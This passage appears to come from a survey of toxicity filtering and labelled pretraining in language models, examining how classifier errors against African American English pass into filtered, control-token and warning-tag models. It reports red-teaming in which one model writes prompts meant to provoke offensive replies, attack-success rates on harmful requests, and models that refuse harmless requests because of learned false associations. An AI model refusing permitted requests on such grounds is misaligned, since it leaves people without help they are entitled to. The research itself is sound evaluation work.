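For the dialect test, Xu and colleagues used pairs of tweets that expressed the same message in AAE and in white-aligned English, and kept those that Perspective rated non-toxic. A difference in the amount of abuse therefore could not easily explain the results. They also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets that contained minority identity terms. Using Perspective to select tweets probably excluded some harmless AAE tweets that it wrongly scores as toxic. Detoxification may affect those tweets most, so the test could understate the problem.

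They measured perplexity, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms. This means the loss rose by about 0.74 on the former and 1.46 on the latter, or about twice as much. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on the AAE tweets. These tweets were non-toxic, at least according to Perspective, so the methods made the model worse at more than abuse.

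Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Before any treatment, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest tested setting, it was almost 400 times as high. This figure shows which dialect the method pushes the model away from, but it is a weaker guide to how bad the model's replies would be, because perplexity becomes enormous whenever a method makes the correct token nearly impossible. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was close to infinite.

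Xu and colleagues had models detoxified by four methods continue the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. Crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually reduced quality too. More than 80% of the crowdworkers found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt than the original model's, and every method except DAPT produced less fluent text.

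Quality was even lower on every measure after AAE prompts. The continuations tended to go off topic. Annotators preferred GeDi's continuation for relevance half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones. In one example, GeDi continued an AAE sentence about a man being disrespectful to a woman with a garbled phrase about an unlimited number of visitors.

Output filtering doesn't change the model, so its perplexity stays the same. Yet the continuations produced with filtering were also worse after AAE prompts. This is a practical case of the problem Welbl and colleagues described, where a measure based on probabilities doesn't capture a difference that readers notice.

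Xu and colleagues blame common errors in labelled comments, which cause each method to steer the model away from AAE and identity terms as well as abuse. But they did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels. They also trained the methods on forum comments and tested them on tweets, and this mismatch accounts for some of the damage in both dialects. If AAE tweets differ more from forum comments than white-aligned tweets do, the mismatch could also explain part of the gap between the dialects.

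### What else toxicity filters cost

A developer might accept worse results for some groups if filtering made the model better in other ways. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured several of these trade-offs in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* by training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile. Their starting version of C4 had not been filtered with the word list, and their Perspective thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3, were closer to normal practice. They also tested the word list and an inverse filter, which removes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

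The table gives the average percentage change from a model trained on all of C4. A negative number is an improvement for toxic generation and a loss for the other two measures.

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
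| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Word list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |
| Inverse filter | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The average losses are small except at the strictest threshold, where the model became noticeably worse at detecting toxicity. Most of that drop came from DynaHate, a set of deliberately difficult examples. The model's score on DynaHate's fourth round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while its score on ToxiGen's machine-written statements fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. A model trained on little toxic text may still recognise ordinary cases but miss the hard ones. Welbl and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained a small toxicity classifier on their models' internal representations. Its F1 score fell from 0.78 with the standard model to 0.73 with the most filtered one.

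Outside content moderation, a heavily filtered model may make more mistakes if developers use it to rate the next corpus, although neither study tested this.

The word list removed nearly as much data as the classifier did at a threshold of 0.5 and hurt toxicity detection just as much, but it reduced toxic generation by only 26%, compared with 35% for the classifier.

The fall in question answering is harder to explain. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the cause might be having less data. But the score went up when the inverse filter removed 8% of the data, so the kind of text removed may matter too. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were on average 2.5 times as long as the rest and had higher quality scores. In the Pile, books had high quality scores but also more profane and sexual content than other sources. A toxicity filter can therefore remove long, well-written documents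 along with abuse.

Quality filters had the opposite effect. When Longpre and colleagues removed low-quality documents from C4, question answering improved by 0.7% to 2.5% on average, but toxic generation rose by 7% to 11%. If a developer applies both kinds of filter, the quality filter may partly undo the effects of the other.

Longpre and colleagues trained each version of the model only once, so differences of about one percentage point could be chance. They used Perspective both to filter the text and to score the models' output, without human ratings as a check, so some of the 52% reduction in toxic generation could come from the model avoiding words that Perspective wrongly associates with toxicity. They did not measure loss by dialect or social group, and some groups could have lost more than the averages show.

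A newer experiment, reported in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), makes a stronger case for keeping toxic text. Li, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% while keeping the amount of C4 text constant, which avoids the problem of shrinking the corpus. They trained each version twice.

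Toxicity detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan in the training data rose. The base models also wrote more toxic text, but they were easier to detoxify afterwards. The table compares the model trained without 4chan with the one trained on 10% 4chan. Perspective scored their continuations of toxic and harmless ToxiGen statements from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
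|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering of internal activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| DPO (training on preferred answers) | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Li and colleagues attribute this to how models represent concepts. With very little toxic text, a model may store toxicity together with unrelated features, so suppressing it disturbs other abilities. With more examples, the model forms a more separate representation that developers can suppress cleanly. The benefit peaked at about 10% toxic text, and the researchers caution that the best share will differ for other models.

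This weakens the argument for removing real abuse, but it doesn't measure the harm of false positives. Posts from 4chan can't replace harmless AAE or ordinary writing about gay people. If a developer followed the recipe and added abuse to a corpus from which a biased filter had already removed harmless text by minorities, the model would probably still be worse at that kind of text.

### Larger and newer models

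Nobody appears to have repeated the group loss measurements of Welbl and colleagues on a larger or newer model. Cost is one likely reason. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues called pretraining a large model several times "quite expensive", and instead detoxified finished models with between 126 million and 530 billion parameters. Before detoxification, all of the models were almost equally toxic, with between 57% and 59% of prompts leading to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. They had all been trained on the same corpus, so its content seems to have affected toxicity far more than model size did.

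Group disparities might follow the corpus in the same way, but they might also depend on model size. A larger model might learn a dialect from fewer examples, so removing some would do less harm. It might also have more capacity to learn rare varieties when examples are present, and so lose more when a filter removes them.

Recent work covers parts of the question. Two studies, one by Stranisci and Hardmeier and the other by Deas and colleagues, examined what filters do to corpora but didn't train models on the filtered text. The FineWeb and *SLAyiNG* results come from trained models, but they concern quality filters, not toxicity filters.

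The closest newer experiment on removing toxic text, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), used much smaller models, each trained on about 100 million words in about 30 GPU-hours. Removing sentences that a classifier had labelled toxic made the models less likely to prefer stereotyped sentences, and slightly reduced their general performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences did not reduce stereotyping as much, so the effect was not simply due to having less text. This benefit of filtering doesn't contradict the 2021 results, because a model can become less inclined to stereotype a group and also worse at predicting how members of that group write.

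Most people also use models that have had further training, which could reduce the differences between base models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models pretrained with and without text about AI, both with added synthetic examples of good AI behaviour. Post-training largely removed the gap between them on tests of misaligned behaviour. But Longpre and colleagues found that differences from pretraining persisted after they fine-tuned their models for each task. Neither study tested dialects, so developers would have to measure whether later training repairs a filter's damage to AAE.

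## What a model learns when flagged text is kept and labelled

Developers who label flagged text instead of deleting it avoid one drawback of filtering, because the model still trains on every sentence. But the model also learns which sentences the rater flagged. If it learns this well, the text it produces when asked for unflagged text will reflect the rater's errors as well as its correct decisions. This prediction follows from the mathematics of the method, and experiments have to show how closely real models match it.

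### From a sentence to a control token

Control tokens began as a way to choose a style. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text that began with a code for its source or type, such as Wikipedia, product reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Users could then choose a code to control what the model wrote. Given the opening words "A knife", it wrote a frightening scene with the horror code and a customer review of a kitchen tool with the reviews code.

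Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, replaced the source with a rater's decision. For toxicity, they worked as follows:

1. They split each document into sentences, because their rater, the open classifier Detoxify, had learned mostly from short comments.
2. Detoxify gave each sentence a probability of being toxic. They used the version trained on Jigsaw's data for reducing bias.
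3. They compared each probability with a threshold. Sentences on the harmless side got the token "good" in front of them, and the rest got "bad".
4. They left a random 1% of sentences without a token, so that the model would also see ordinary text.
5. They trained a small model of 124 million parameters to predict the whole sequence, tokens and text together.

For a document with sentences x₁ to xₙ and control tokens c₁ to cₙ, training maximises

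log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so each sentence contributes two terms:

log p(cᵢ | everything before it) + log p(xᵢ | cᵢ and everything before it)

The first term trains the model to predict the next label from the text so far. The second trains it to write a sentence that fits the given label, and the formula that Keskar and colleagues used has only this second term. To generate text, Korbak and colleagues start with "good" and stop the model from producing either control token after that.

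They report a very strict threshold of 0.00056. This only makes sense as a probability of toxicity, so a sentence apparently counted as "good" only if Detoxify gave it about a 1 in 1,800 chance or less of being toxic. Resende and colleagues' harmless sentence "I can't forget you" scored 0.02 on what seems to be the same version of Detoxify, so it would have been labelled "bad". At such a threshold, the "bad" token marks a lot of harmless text, and small differences in score between harmless sentences can decide the label.

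### Why steering with "good" repeats the rater's errors

Suppose a model has learned the labelled corpus perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it writes sentence x after the token "good" is

p(x | good) = p(x) × p(good | x) / p(good)

where p(x) is how common the sentence is in the whole corpus, p(good | x) is the chance that the rater labels it "good", and p(good) is the share of all sentences with that label. The last of these is the same for every sentence, so p(x | good) is proportional to p(x) × p(good | x).

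Detoxify always gives the same sentence the same score, so p(good | x) is either 1 or 0. (The 1% of sentences without a token don't change the result, because Korbak and colleagues chose them at random.) Every sentence that passes becomes slightly more likely, and every sentence that fails gets a probability of zero. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is actually harmful, so a harmless sentence that Detoxify flags is still eliminated, while a carefully worded hateful one that it misses becomes slightly more likely.

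*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment in general as this kind of inference. Developers start with a model of what is likely in the pretraining text and update it on evidence about what people want. In labelled pretraining, that evidence is a classifier's score. If the classifier tends to flag a dialect, its scores serve as evidence that people don't want that dialect.

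Filtering leads to the same formula. If a developer deleted every sentence labelled "bad", the share of sentence x in the remaining corpus would be p(x) / p(good) if x was labelled "good" and zero otherwise. With enough data, a labelled model steered with "good" should write individual sentences with the same frequencies as a model trained on text filtered at the same threshold. The match is less exact for whole documents, because the filtered model learns from documents with gaps where sentences were deleted.

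A language model writes one token at a time, so the steering has to work at that level too. *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation* (2023) gives the standard form, here with "good" as the control token:

p(next token | text so far, good) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × p(good | text so far, next token)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that after "He", the model would normally write "is" 90% of the time and "be" 10% of the time, as in the AAE sentence "He be working". If the rater labels 95% of sentences that begin "He is" as "good", but only 80% of those that begin "He be", steering lowers the probability of "be" from 10% to 8.6%.

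The same thing happens at each later word. Over a whole sentence, the adjustments multiply to exactly p(good | x) / p(good), so they don't build up without limit. A perfectly fitted model steered with a control token therefore reproduces the rater's disparity between dialects without amplifying it. Any amplification has to come from something this calculation leaves out, such as imperfect learning or a different way of choosing words.

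The calculation also covers only the sentence directly after the token. Korbak and colleagues block both tokens during generation, so later sentences have no label, like the random 1% of training sentences, both "good" and "bad", that were left unlabelled. A perfect model would therefore write later sentences in whatever mixture of "good" and "bad" usually follows a "good" one. The first token would influence them only to the extent that neighbouring sentences tend to have the same label. A real model may behave differently because it has seen few unlabelled sentences.

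### How a dialect moves between the labels

An invented example shows how large these effects could be. A corpus contains 1,000,000 harmless sentences, 1% of them in a dialect. The rater wrongly flags 20% of the dialect sentences and 5% of the others.

| | Dialect sentences | Other sentences | Dialect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1.00% |
| Labelled "good" | 8,000 | 940,500 | 0.84% |
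| Labelled "bad" | 2,000 | 49,500 | 3.9% |

The dialect makes up 1% of the corpus but 0.84% of the "good" text, so a model steered with "good" should write it about 16% less often than it appears in the corpus. This modest average drop doesn't show which sentences are missing. If the rater flags every dialect sentence with a particular respelling, the "good" text contains no examples of that spelling, and the steered model should never use it.

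Deleting the flagged sentences would have caused the same drop, but the second effect happens only with labels. The dialect makes up 3.9% of the "bad" text, almost four times its share of the corpus, so it helps to predict the label. After several sentences in the dialect, the model's loss is lower if it gives the next one about a 20% chance of being labelled "bad", compared with 5% for other text, because the rater labelled the sentences at those rates. Training therefore teaches the model to associate the dialect with "bad", even though every sentence in the example is harmless.

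Genuinely toxic text would weaken the association. If the corpus also contained 50,000 toxic sentences, 1% of them in the dialect, and the rater flagged all 50,000, the dialect's share of the "bad" text would fall from 3.9% to 2.5%, while its share of the "good" text would stay at 0.84%.

Anyone can read such an association out of a labelled model. Keskar and colleagues did so with their source codes, again using Bayes' rule:

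p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c)

Keskar and colleagues ranked the codes by how likely each made a given sentence. The sentence "I don't think women should be allowed to vote" matched Reddit forums about Christianity, atheism and unpopular opinions. They stress that the method relies on cultural associations in the training data and does not measure whether a statement is true or acceptable. Even adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" changed the ranking.

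A developer could use the same method to turn a labelled model into a toxicity detector, but the results would depend heavily on the choice of p(c). Keskar and colleagues treated all codes as equally common, because the real frequencies gave too much weight to the largest sources. In the invented example, the real frequencies give a dialect sentence a 20% chance of being "bad" if the model knows only its dialect. With equal frequencies, that rises to 82%, compared with 49% for a sentence not in the dialect. If a developer instead steered the model with "bad" to produce examples of toxic writing, the dialect would appear 4.6 times as often as with "good", and a classifier trained on those examples could again learn to associate the dialect with toxicity.

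PaLM 2, the Google model with control tokens based on Perspective API scores, shows a hint of this kind of inheritance. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) compared Perspective's scores with PaLM 2's own safety ratings on 12,700 texts and found a correlation. It conjectures that PaLM 2's ratings are poorly calibrated because of Perspective. This is weak evidence, because any two reasonable toxicity ratings should be correlated, and the comparison can't show whether the control tokens were responsible.

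### What the labelled model has that a filtered model lacks

The two methods produce the same "good" sentences only if the model has ample data. The labelled model has also learned the flagged text, because its knowledge of the whole corpus combines both parts:

p(x) = p(good) × p(x | good) + p(bad) × p(x | bad)

In the example, a model trained on the labelled data still learns the dialect's words and grammar from the 2,000 flagged sentences, which filtering would have removed. Without steering, it could therefore be better than a filtered model at understanding and continuing text in the dialect, although it would have learned to associate some of that text with the label "bad".

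When data is scarce, the flagged text may also improve what the model writes after "good", because much of what it learns about spelling, grammar and facts from "bad" text also applies to "good" text. Some evidence for this comes from outside language modelling. *Decision Transformer* (2021) trained models on recorded attempts at games and other tasks, together with the score each attempt achieved, and then prompted them for high-scoring play. These models did as well as or better than models that imitated only the best-scoring attempts. Korbak and colleagues point out that their method works on the same principle. But the result doesn't show that labelling protects a dialect, because the low-scoring attempts really were worse, whereas a false positive is a good example with the wrong label.

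The comparison between filtering and labelling also depends on whether each decision covers a sentence or a whole document. Korbak and colleagues averaged the scores over each document and deleted it if the average exceeded a reported threshold of 0.00078. They then repeated the remaining documents to keep the amount of training constant. Suppose a document has 20 sentences, and "I can't forget you" scores 0.02 while the other 19 score zero. The average is 0.001, so the filter deletes the whole document. The labelling method would mark one sentence as "bad" and the other 19 as "good". Any difference between the two trained models could therefore come from labelling, or from judging text in smaller pieces.

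A model trained on filtered data learns no "bad" label for a dialect, but it may still treat the dialect as different. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models trained without a subject such as medicine could still recognise text about it almost as well as a baseline, and that the gap shrank for larger models. One explanation is that a model can tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The same paper predicts that toxicity will be harder to recognise, because the words in toxic sentences also appear in harmless ones. This fits the drop in toxicity detection that Longpre and colleagues measured in filtered models. A dialect with distinctive spellings might be more like medicine. If so, a model trained on very little of it could recognise the dialect as unfamiliar, and later refusal training could teach it to associate that unfamiliarity with refusal.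 Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Labels in ordinary words

The label can be plain English instead of a special token. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) put a plain-English label at the start of the text. They divided their corpus into 2,000-token samples, scored each with Perspective API, and tried two kinds of label.

| | MEDA | INST |
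|---|---|---|
| Form of the label | A score | A description or an instruction |
| Samples scoring 0.5 or more | "toxicity: 0.5" | For example, "This is a toxic post. Post:" |
| Samples scoring below 0.1 | "toxicity: 0.1" | For example, "This is a non-toxic post. Post:" |
| Share of corpus labelled toxic | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Share of corpus labelled non-toxic | 17.3% | 31.1% |

MEDA labels samples by band rather than by exact score, so every sample in the top band gets "0.5", even if it scored 0.8. A variant with the exact scores reduced toxicity less. Both methods also randomly leave some samples in each band unlabelled, for much the same reason that Korbak and colleagues left out 1% of their tokens. To get harmless text, the user puts the non-toxic label in front of a prompt.

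Unlike the "good" and "bad" scheme, this one leaves a gap between its thresholds. About 61% of the samples scored between 0.1 and 0.5 and got no label. A harmless text with a moderately high score avoids the toxic label but doesn't get the non-toxic one either. For example, Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and Resende and colleagues' respelled version at 0.24, so if each were a whole sample, only the first could get the non-toxic label.

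This can reduce a dialect's share a lot with hardly any false "toxic" labels. Suppose 35% of ordinary harmless samples score below 0.1, but only 20% of harmless samples in a dialect that makes up 1% of the corpus do. The dialect's share of the text labelled non-toxic is then about 0.57%, a larger drop than in the previous example.

By Bayes' rule, a perfect model steered with the non-toxic label would write as if it had learned only from the samples that scored below 0.1, which were 34.6% of the total. Prabhumoye and colleagues compared their labels with a filter that replaced samples scoring 0.5 or more, only 4.1% of the corpus, with non-toxic ones. The steering is therefore much more selective than the filter. If the steered model writes less toxic text than the filtered one, part of the reason may be the lower threshold rather than the labelling.

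Labels on long samples can also correlate with genre. In this corpus, Perspective scored 18% of the samples from BookCorpus2, a collection of books, at 0.5 or more, but less than 1% of those from Wikipedia. A model can therefore learn to associate the toxic label with the style of a book, just as it can with a dialect. Some of the high-scoring book samples are no doubt toxic by any standard, but the model would also associate the label with harmless writing in the same style.

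A new control token has no meaning until training gives it one, but plain words such as "toxic" and "non-toxic" also carry associations from other text. One of the INST labels is an instruction to produce text "in a respectable manner". If people on the web describe standard English as respectable more often than AAE, this label could discourage AAE even where Perspective had scored it fairly. This is only a possibility, and the effect would be hard to separate from that of the scores. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge the more direct problem that Perspective is biased against marginalised groups and that inaccurate scores would affect both methods.

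### A warning tag and a search that avoids it

The tag that Maini and colleagues scatter through flagged text works in a different direction. A control token comes first and tells the model what kind of sentence follows. The warning tag appears at random points inside the text, so the model learns to judge from what it has read whether a tag is likely to come next. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, explain that the model learns to predict the tag as ordinary text. The tag has a 5% chance of appearing at each position in flagged text and none elsewhere, so if no tag has appeared yet, a perfect model would estimate

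p(tag comes next | text so far) = 0.05 × p(the rater flagged this text | text so far)

With the error rates from the dialect example, the probability of a tag would be 1% after some harmless text in the dialect and 0.25% after other harmless text. Both figures should fall as the text gets longer, because each position without a tag is evidence that the rater didn't flag the text. After 50 more tokens, they would be about 0.09% and 0.02%, so the tag would still be more than four times as likely after the dialect.

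Maini and colleagues use these probabilities in a procedure called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps several drafts of a text going at once and extends the most probable ones. The safe version adds a check:

1. The model extends each draft with several likely next tokens, which gives a larger set of candidates.
2. For each candidate, the software finds the probability that the warning tag would come next.
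3. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps those that the model considers most likely as text. Sam and colleagues kept ten.
5. It repeats these steps for every new token.

The third step uses only the candidates' ranking by tag probability, so it discards half of them even when all are harmless, and a candidate at 0.09% can lose to one at 0.02%. A small false association could therefore have a much larger effect here than with a control token.

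Suppose half of the candidates continue a reply in the dialect, half continue it in standard English, and they are otherwise alike. Steering with "good" would reduce the dialect's share from 50% to about 46%, given the same error rates. Safe Beam Search would remove every dialect candidate in one step. If other differences in wording kept some of them in, the procedure would filter them again at every later token. Bayes' rule keeps the adjustments from building up under a control token, but Safe Beam Search doesn't follow Bayes' rule, so that limit doesn't apply.

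This is an inference from the algorithm, and the example exaggerates the effect by making the candidates differ only in dialect. Real candidates also differ in meaning, which should often affect the tag probability more. Many steps offer no choice between dialects. The prediction also depends on whether the rater behind the tags over-flags dialects, which Maini and colleagues did not measure.

Maini and colleagues found that their rater over-flags harmless text in general, giving too many harmless texts a score above 0. Two Llama models they tried but did not choose gave high risk scores to many safe pages. One scored an article about motorised sunglasses 4 out of 5 for supposedly suggesting self-harm and radiation exposure. A filter that makes such errors removes harmless text, but if the text is kept and tagged, the model trained on it learns to predict a warning after harmless writing.

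Sometimes the model generates the tag. Sam and colleagues call this a short circuit because generation stops there, and they suggest the developer show a standard refusal instead. A model that has learned a false association could then refuse a harmless request. They found that models using Safe Beam Search refused harmless requests modestly more often overall when tagging began early in pretraining, but they did not compare dialects.

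Early tagging also affected the model's internal representations. Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of the model's last layer, and it separated safe from unsafe text most cleanly when the model had seen tags from the start. They interpret this as a sign that the tag had become a better guide to unsafe content. But GPT-4o-mini labelled the text for this test as safe or unsafe, and part of the rater that placed the tags had been trained on its judgments, so the result partly measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini.

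## What experiments with labelled pretraining measured

In theory, a model that has learned its labels perfectly repeats the classifier's errors whenever someone steers it with the label "good". Researchers have trained several models on labelled text, the largest with 8.3 billion parameters, and steering made the models much less toxic or made harmful replies easier to prevent. But none of the main experiments compared dialects or social groups, and in two of them the same classifier labelled the text and scored the results.

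### Detoxify as labeller and judge

Korbak and colleagues trained their 124-million-parameter models on 3.32 billion tokens from 1.95 million documents in the Pile. To measure toxicity, they had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and scored them with Detoxify. The average score was 0.0141 for the ordinarily trained model and 0.0011 for the labelled model steered with "good", almost thirteen times lower. Filtering gave the second-lowest score.

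The researchers also tested the models with prompts that another language model wrote to provoke offensive replies. Over ten rounds, that model used the most successful prompts as examples for writing new ones. Detoxify again scored the replies, and those to the best prompts averaged 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the labelled one.

The labelled model lost little general ability. It was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model on LAMBADA. After fine-tuning on eight language-understanding tasks, it averaged 71.4, compared with 72.1 for the ordinary model and 71.0 for the filtered one. Those differences are about as large as the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs.

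Korbak and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted 4,096 texts written by GPT-3, by averaging

log [ p(text) under GPT-3 / p(text) under the model ]

This is the model's loss on each whole text minus GPT-3's loss. Every text had "good" in front of it, so the measure includes any harm steering does to prediction. But it is an average over texts GPT-3 wrote, and few of those were likely to be in AAE. The highest share of AAE documents that Deas and colleagues found in any corpus was 0.18%. At that rate, about seven of the 4,096 texts would be in AAE, so the steered model could get far worse at predicting the dialect without changing the average much. The same calculation on a set of AAE texts would have given a loss for the dialect.

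The labelled model used a less varied vocabulary than the ordinary one. It may only have written fewer swear words, or it may also have stopped using some dialect words and spellings. The paper doesn't list the words that became rarer.

### Why Detoxify can't check its own labels

Suppose a rater scores harmless dialect sentences 0.5, open abuse 0.9, and carefully worded hatred 0. A developer labels every sentence that scores above 0 as "bad", and a model learns the labels perfectly. The table shows what the model would write in 1,000 sentences.

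| Kind of sentence | Rater's score | Without steering | Steered with "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, harmless | 0 | 940 | 969 |
| Dialect, harmless | 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| Openly abusive | 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| Carefully worded hatred | 0 | 30 | 31 |
| Average score | | 0.019 | 0 |
| Sentences that are really harmful | | 40 | 31 |

After steering, more than three quarters of the harmful sentences remain, although the rater detects no toxicity. Over half of the fall in the average score came from removing harmless dialect. Nobody could discover either fact from the scores, because the rater makes the same mistakes when it grades the output as when it labelled the corpus.

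A rater that flagged only the word "Tuesday" would produce an equally large drop in the model's average score, because the model would learn to avoid the word and its score would fall to zero. A large drop therefore shows that the model has learned the labels, regardless of what they measure.

Detoxify is a much better rater than that, and the prompts that provoked the models were mostly plain insults, so the labelled model was surely less abusive. It is unclear how much less, because nobody has counted the harmless texts that Detoxify scored as toxic. Resende and colleagues give examples of such errors. The version of Detoxify that Korbak and colleagues used gave "You're white" a score of 0.25 and "You're black" 0.89. If 1% of the ordinary model's texts were harmless but scored 0.53, like the respelled "Cant fuhgit you", they would account for more than a third of its average score of 0.0141.

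Detoxify's errors on AAE also vary with the kind of text. When Resende and colleagues controlled for features such as swearing and grammar, the number of AAE expressions in a text had no significant effect on this version's scores for tweets, but it raised the scores for film reviews and interviews. A single average correction for dialect therefore wouldn't work for every kind of text.

Taking labels from a different source removes part of the problem. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training. When they steered the model with Wikipedia's address, Detoxify's average score for its output fell. The labels didn't come from Detoxify, so the result was not built into the method in the same way. The address also lowered the scores of an ordinary model, though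 by less, presumably because its training text contained web addresses.

But using a labeller separate from the judge isn't enough if both have the same bias. Wikipedia contains very little AAE, so a model steered towards its style would probably write less of the dialect, which would improve the model's Detoxify scores if Detoxify over-flags AAE. Using Perspective API to check a model trained on Detoxify's labels has a similar weakness, because both classifiers learned from comments that Jigsaw collected.

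### Plain-English labels in larger models

Prabhumoye and colleagues trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on two amounts of text, and later added a model with 8.3 billion. They gave each model the openings of about 100,000 web sentences and had it write 25 short continuations of each. Toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one continuation counts as toxic. Maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all the openings. The table shows how much each measure fell compared with an ordinary model of the same size.

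| Method | Toxicity probability, smaller models | Maximum toxicity, smaller models | Toxicity probability, 8.3 billion | Maximum toxicity, 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, with replacement text | −17% | −8% | −20% | −8% |
| INST, with the non-toxic label | −61% | −29% | −70% | −34% |

With INST, which states the label in a sentence, the smaller models had a toxicity probability of only 0.14. The method worked slightly better in the largest model.

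Nearly all of the benefit depended on the user adding the label. Without it, the reduction was only about 7%, which was 54 percentage points smaller and less than filtering achieved. If the rater's errors followed the same pattern, a model trained on labels might treat dialects fairly evenly until a user added the label, so it would be important to test the model with and without it.

The comparison with filtering also favours the labels, because the non-toxic label's threshold was 0.1 and the filter's was 0.5. Prabhumoye and colleagues tried stricter filters, at 0.4 and 0.35, in their smallest setting. These improved the average result across all their tests, but INST still did better. They didn't try lower thresholds because they would have struggled to find enough non-toxic text to replace what they removed. So nobody knows how much of the advantage would remain if both methods used 0.1.

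Perspective API both labelled the corpus and scored the output. Prabhumoye and colleagues defend this by citing Wang and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.97 between Perspective's scores and human ratings. With a correlation that high, at least part of the measured drop in toxicity is probably real. But a correlation across all texts can be high even if Perspective misjudges a dialect that makes up a tiny share of them. In tests by Welbl and colleagues, for example, Perspective's scores differed between dialects, but people saw no clear difference.

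Toxicity classifiers also aren't designed to assess whether a statement about a group is true, as an example in the paper shows. Asked to continue a sentence about a woman's claims regarding African Americans, the ordinary model wrote that they are all lazy. The model steered with the INST label wrote that African Americans in Philadelphia "have been treated as equals when it comes to voting rights". The second continuation is much less offensive, but it replaces a stereotype with an overly favorable claim about history.

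### Detecting offensive text

Prabhumoye and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise offensive writing. Each model was given 32 labelled examples and then classified new texts by whether they were offensive, whether the insult was intentional, whether the language was lewd, and whether the target was a group or an individual. The researchers averaged the AUC over the four tasks and did not use the control labels.

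| Method | Smaller models | 8.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, with replacement text | +2.5% | +11.5% |
| INST | +1.3% | +12.7% |

Labelling slightly improved the smaller models' detection of toxic text, but filtering improved it more, so removing toxic text doesn't always make a model worse at recognising it. In a separate comparison, detection got 8% worse when the researchers removed the 2.5% of documents that scored above 0.5 and didn't replace them. The lack of replacement text may explain the difference, but the cause isn't certain because Perspective scored whole documents in that comparison and samples of 2,000 tokens in the main experiment.

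These tasks, often called bias detection tasks, measure whether a model can find bias in a text. A model can do well on them on average while making biased errors itself. Suppose a test has 100 offensive texts and 100 harmless ones, and four of the harmless texts are in AAE. A model ranks everything correctly except that it rates those four as more offensive than all the offensive texts. Its AUC is 0.96, but it is zero when only the four AAE texts are compared with the offensive ones. A second model that ranks the AAE texts correctly but makes scattered mistakes elsewhere might have an AUC of 0.94, and so look worse. The group measures that Borkan and colleagues developed would show the difference, but Prabhumoye and colleagues report only the average.

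The test labels could also hide the problem. If the annotators had marked harmless AAE as offensive, as annotators did in the older tweet datasets, a model that made the same mistake would score higher for it.

Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that filtering helped because the filtered model had seen so little toxic text that it assigned such text a low probability, which made toxic text easier to recognise. If the filter had also removed much of the AAE, the model would assign harmless AAE a low probability too, and could mistake it for offensive text even while its average accuracy went up. Results by dialect would help show whether this happens, but no one has checked.

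### Warning tags and harmful requests

Maini and colleagues focused more on whether a model would help someone do harm than on rude language. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. They made most of their comparisons after further fine-tuning the models on mathematics problems, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The table shows the effect of adding safety measures one after another.

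| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.8% |
| Only text that the rater scored as safe | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten versions of mildly unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The above, plus invented refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The above, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The above, plus warning tags and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

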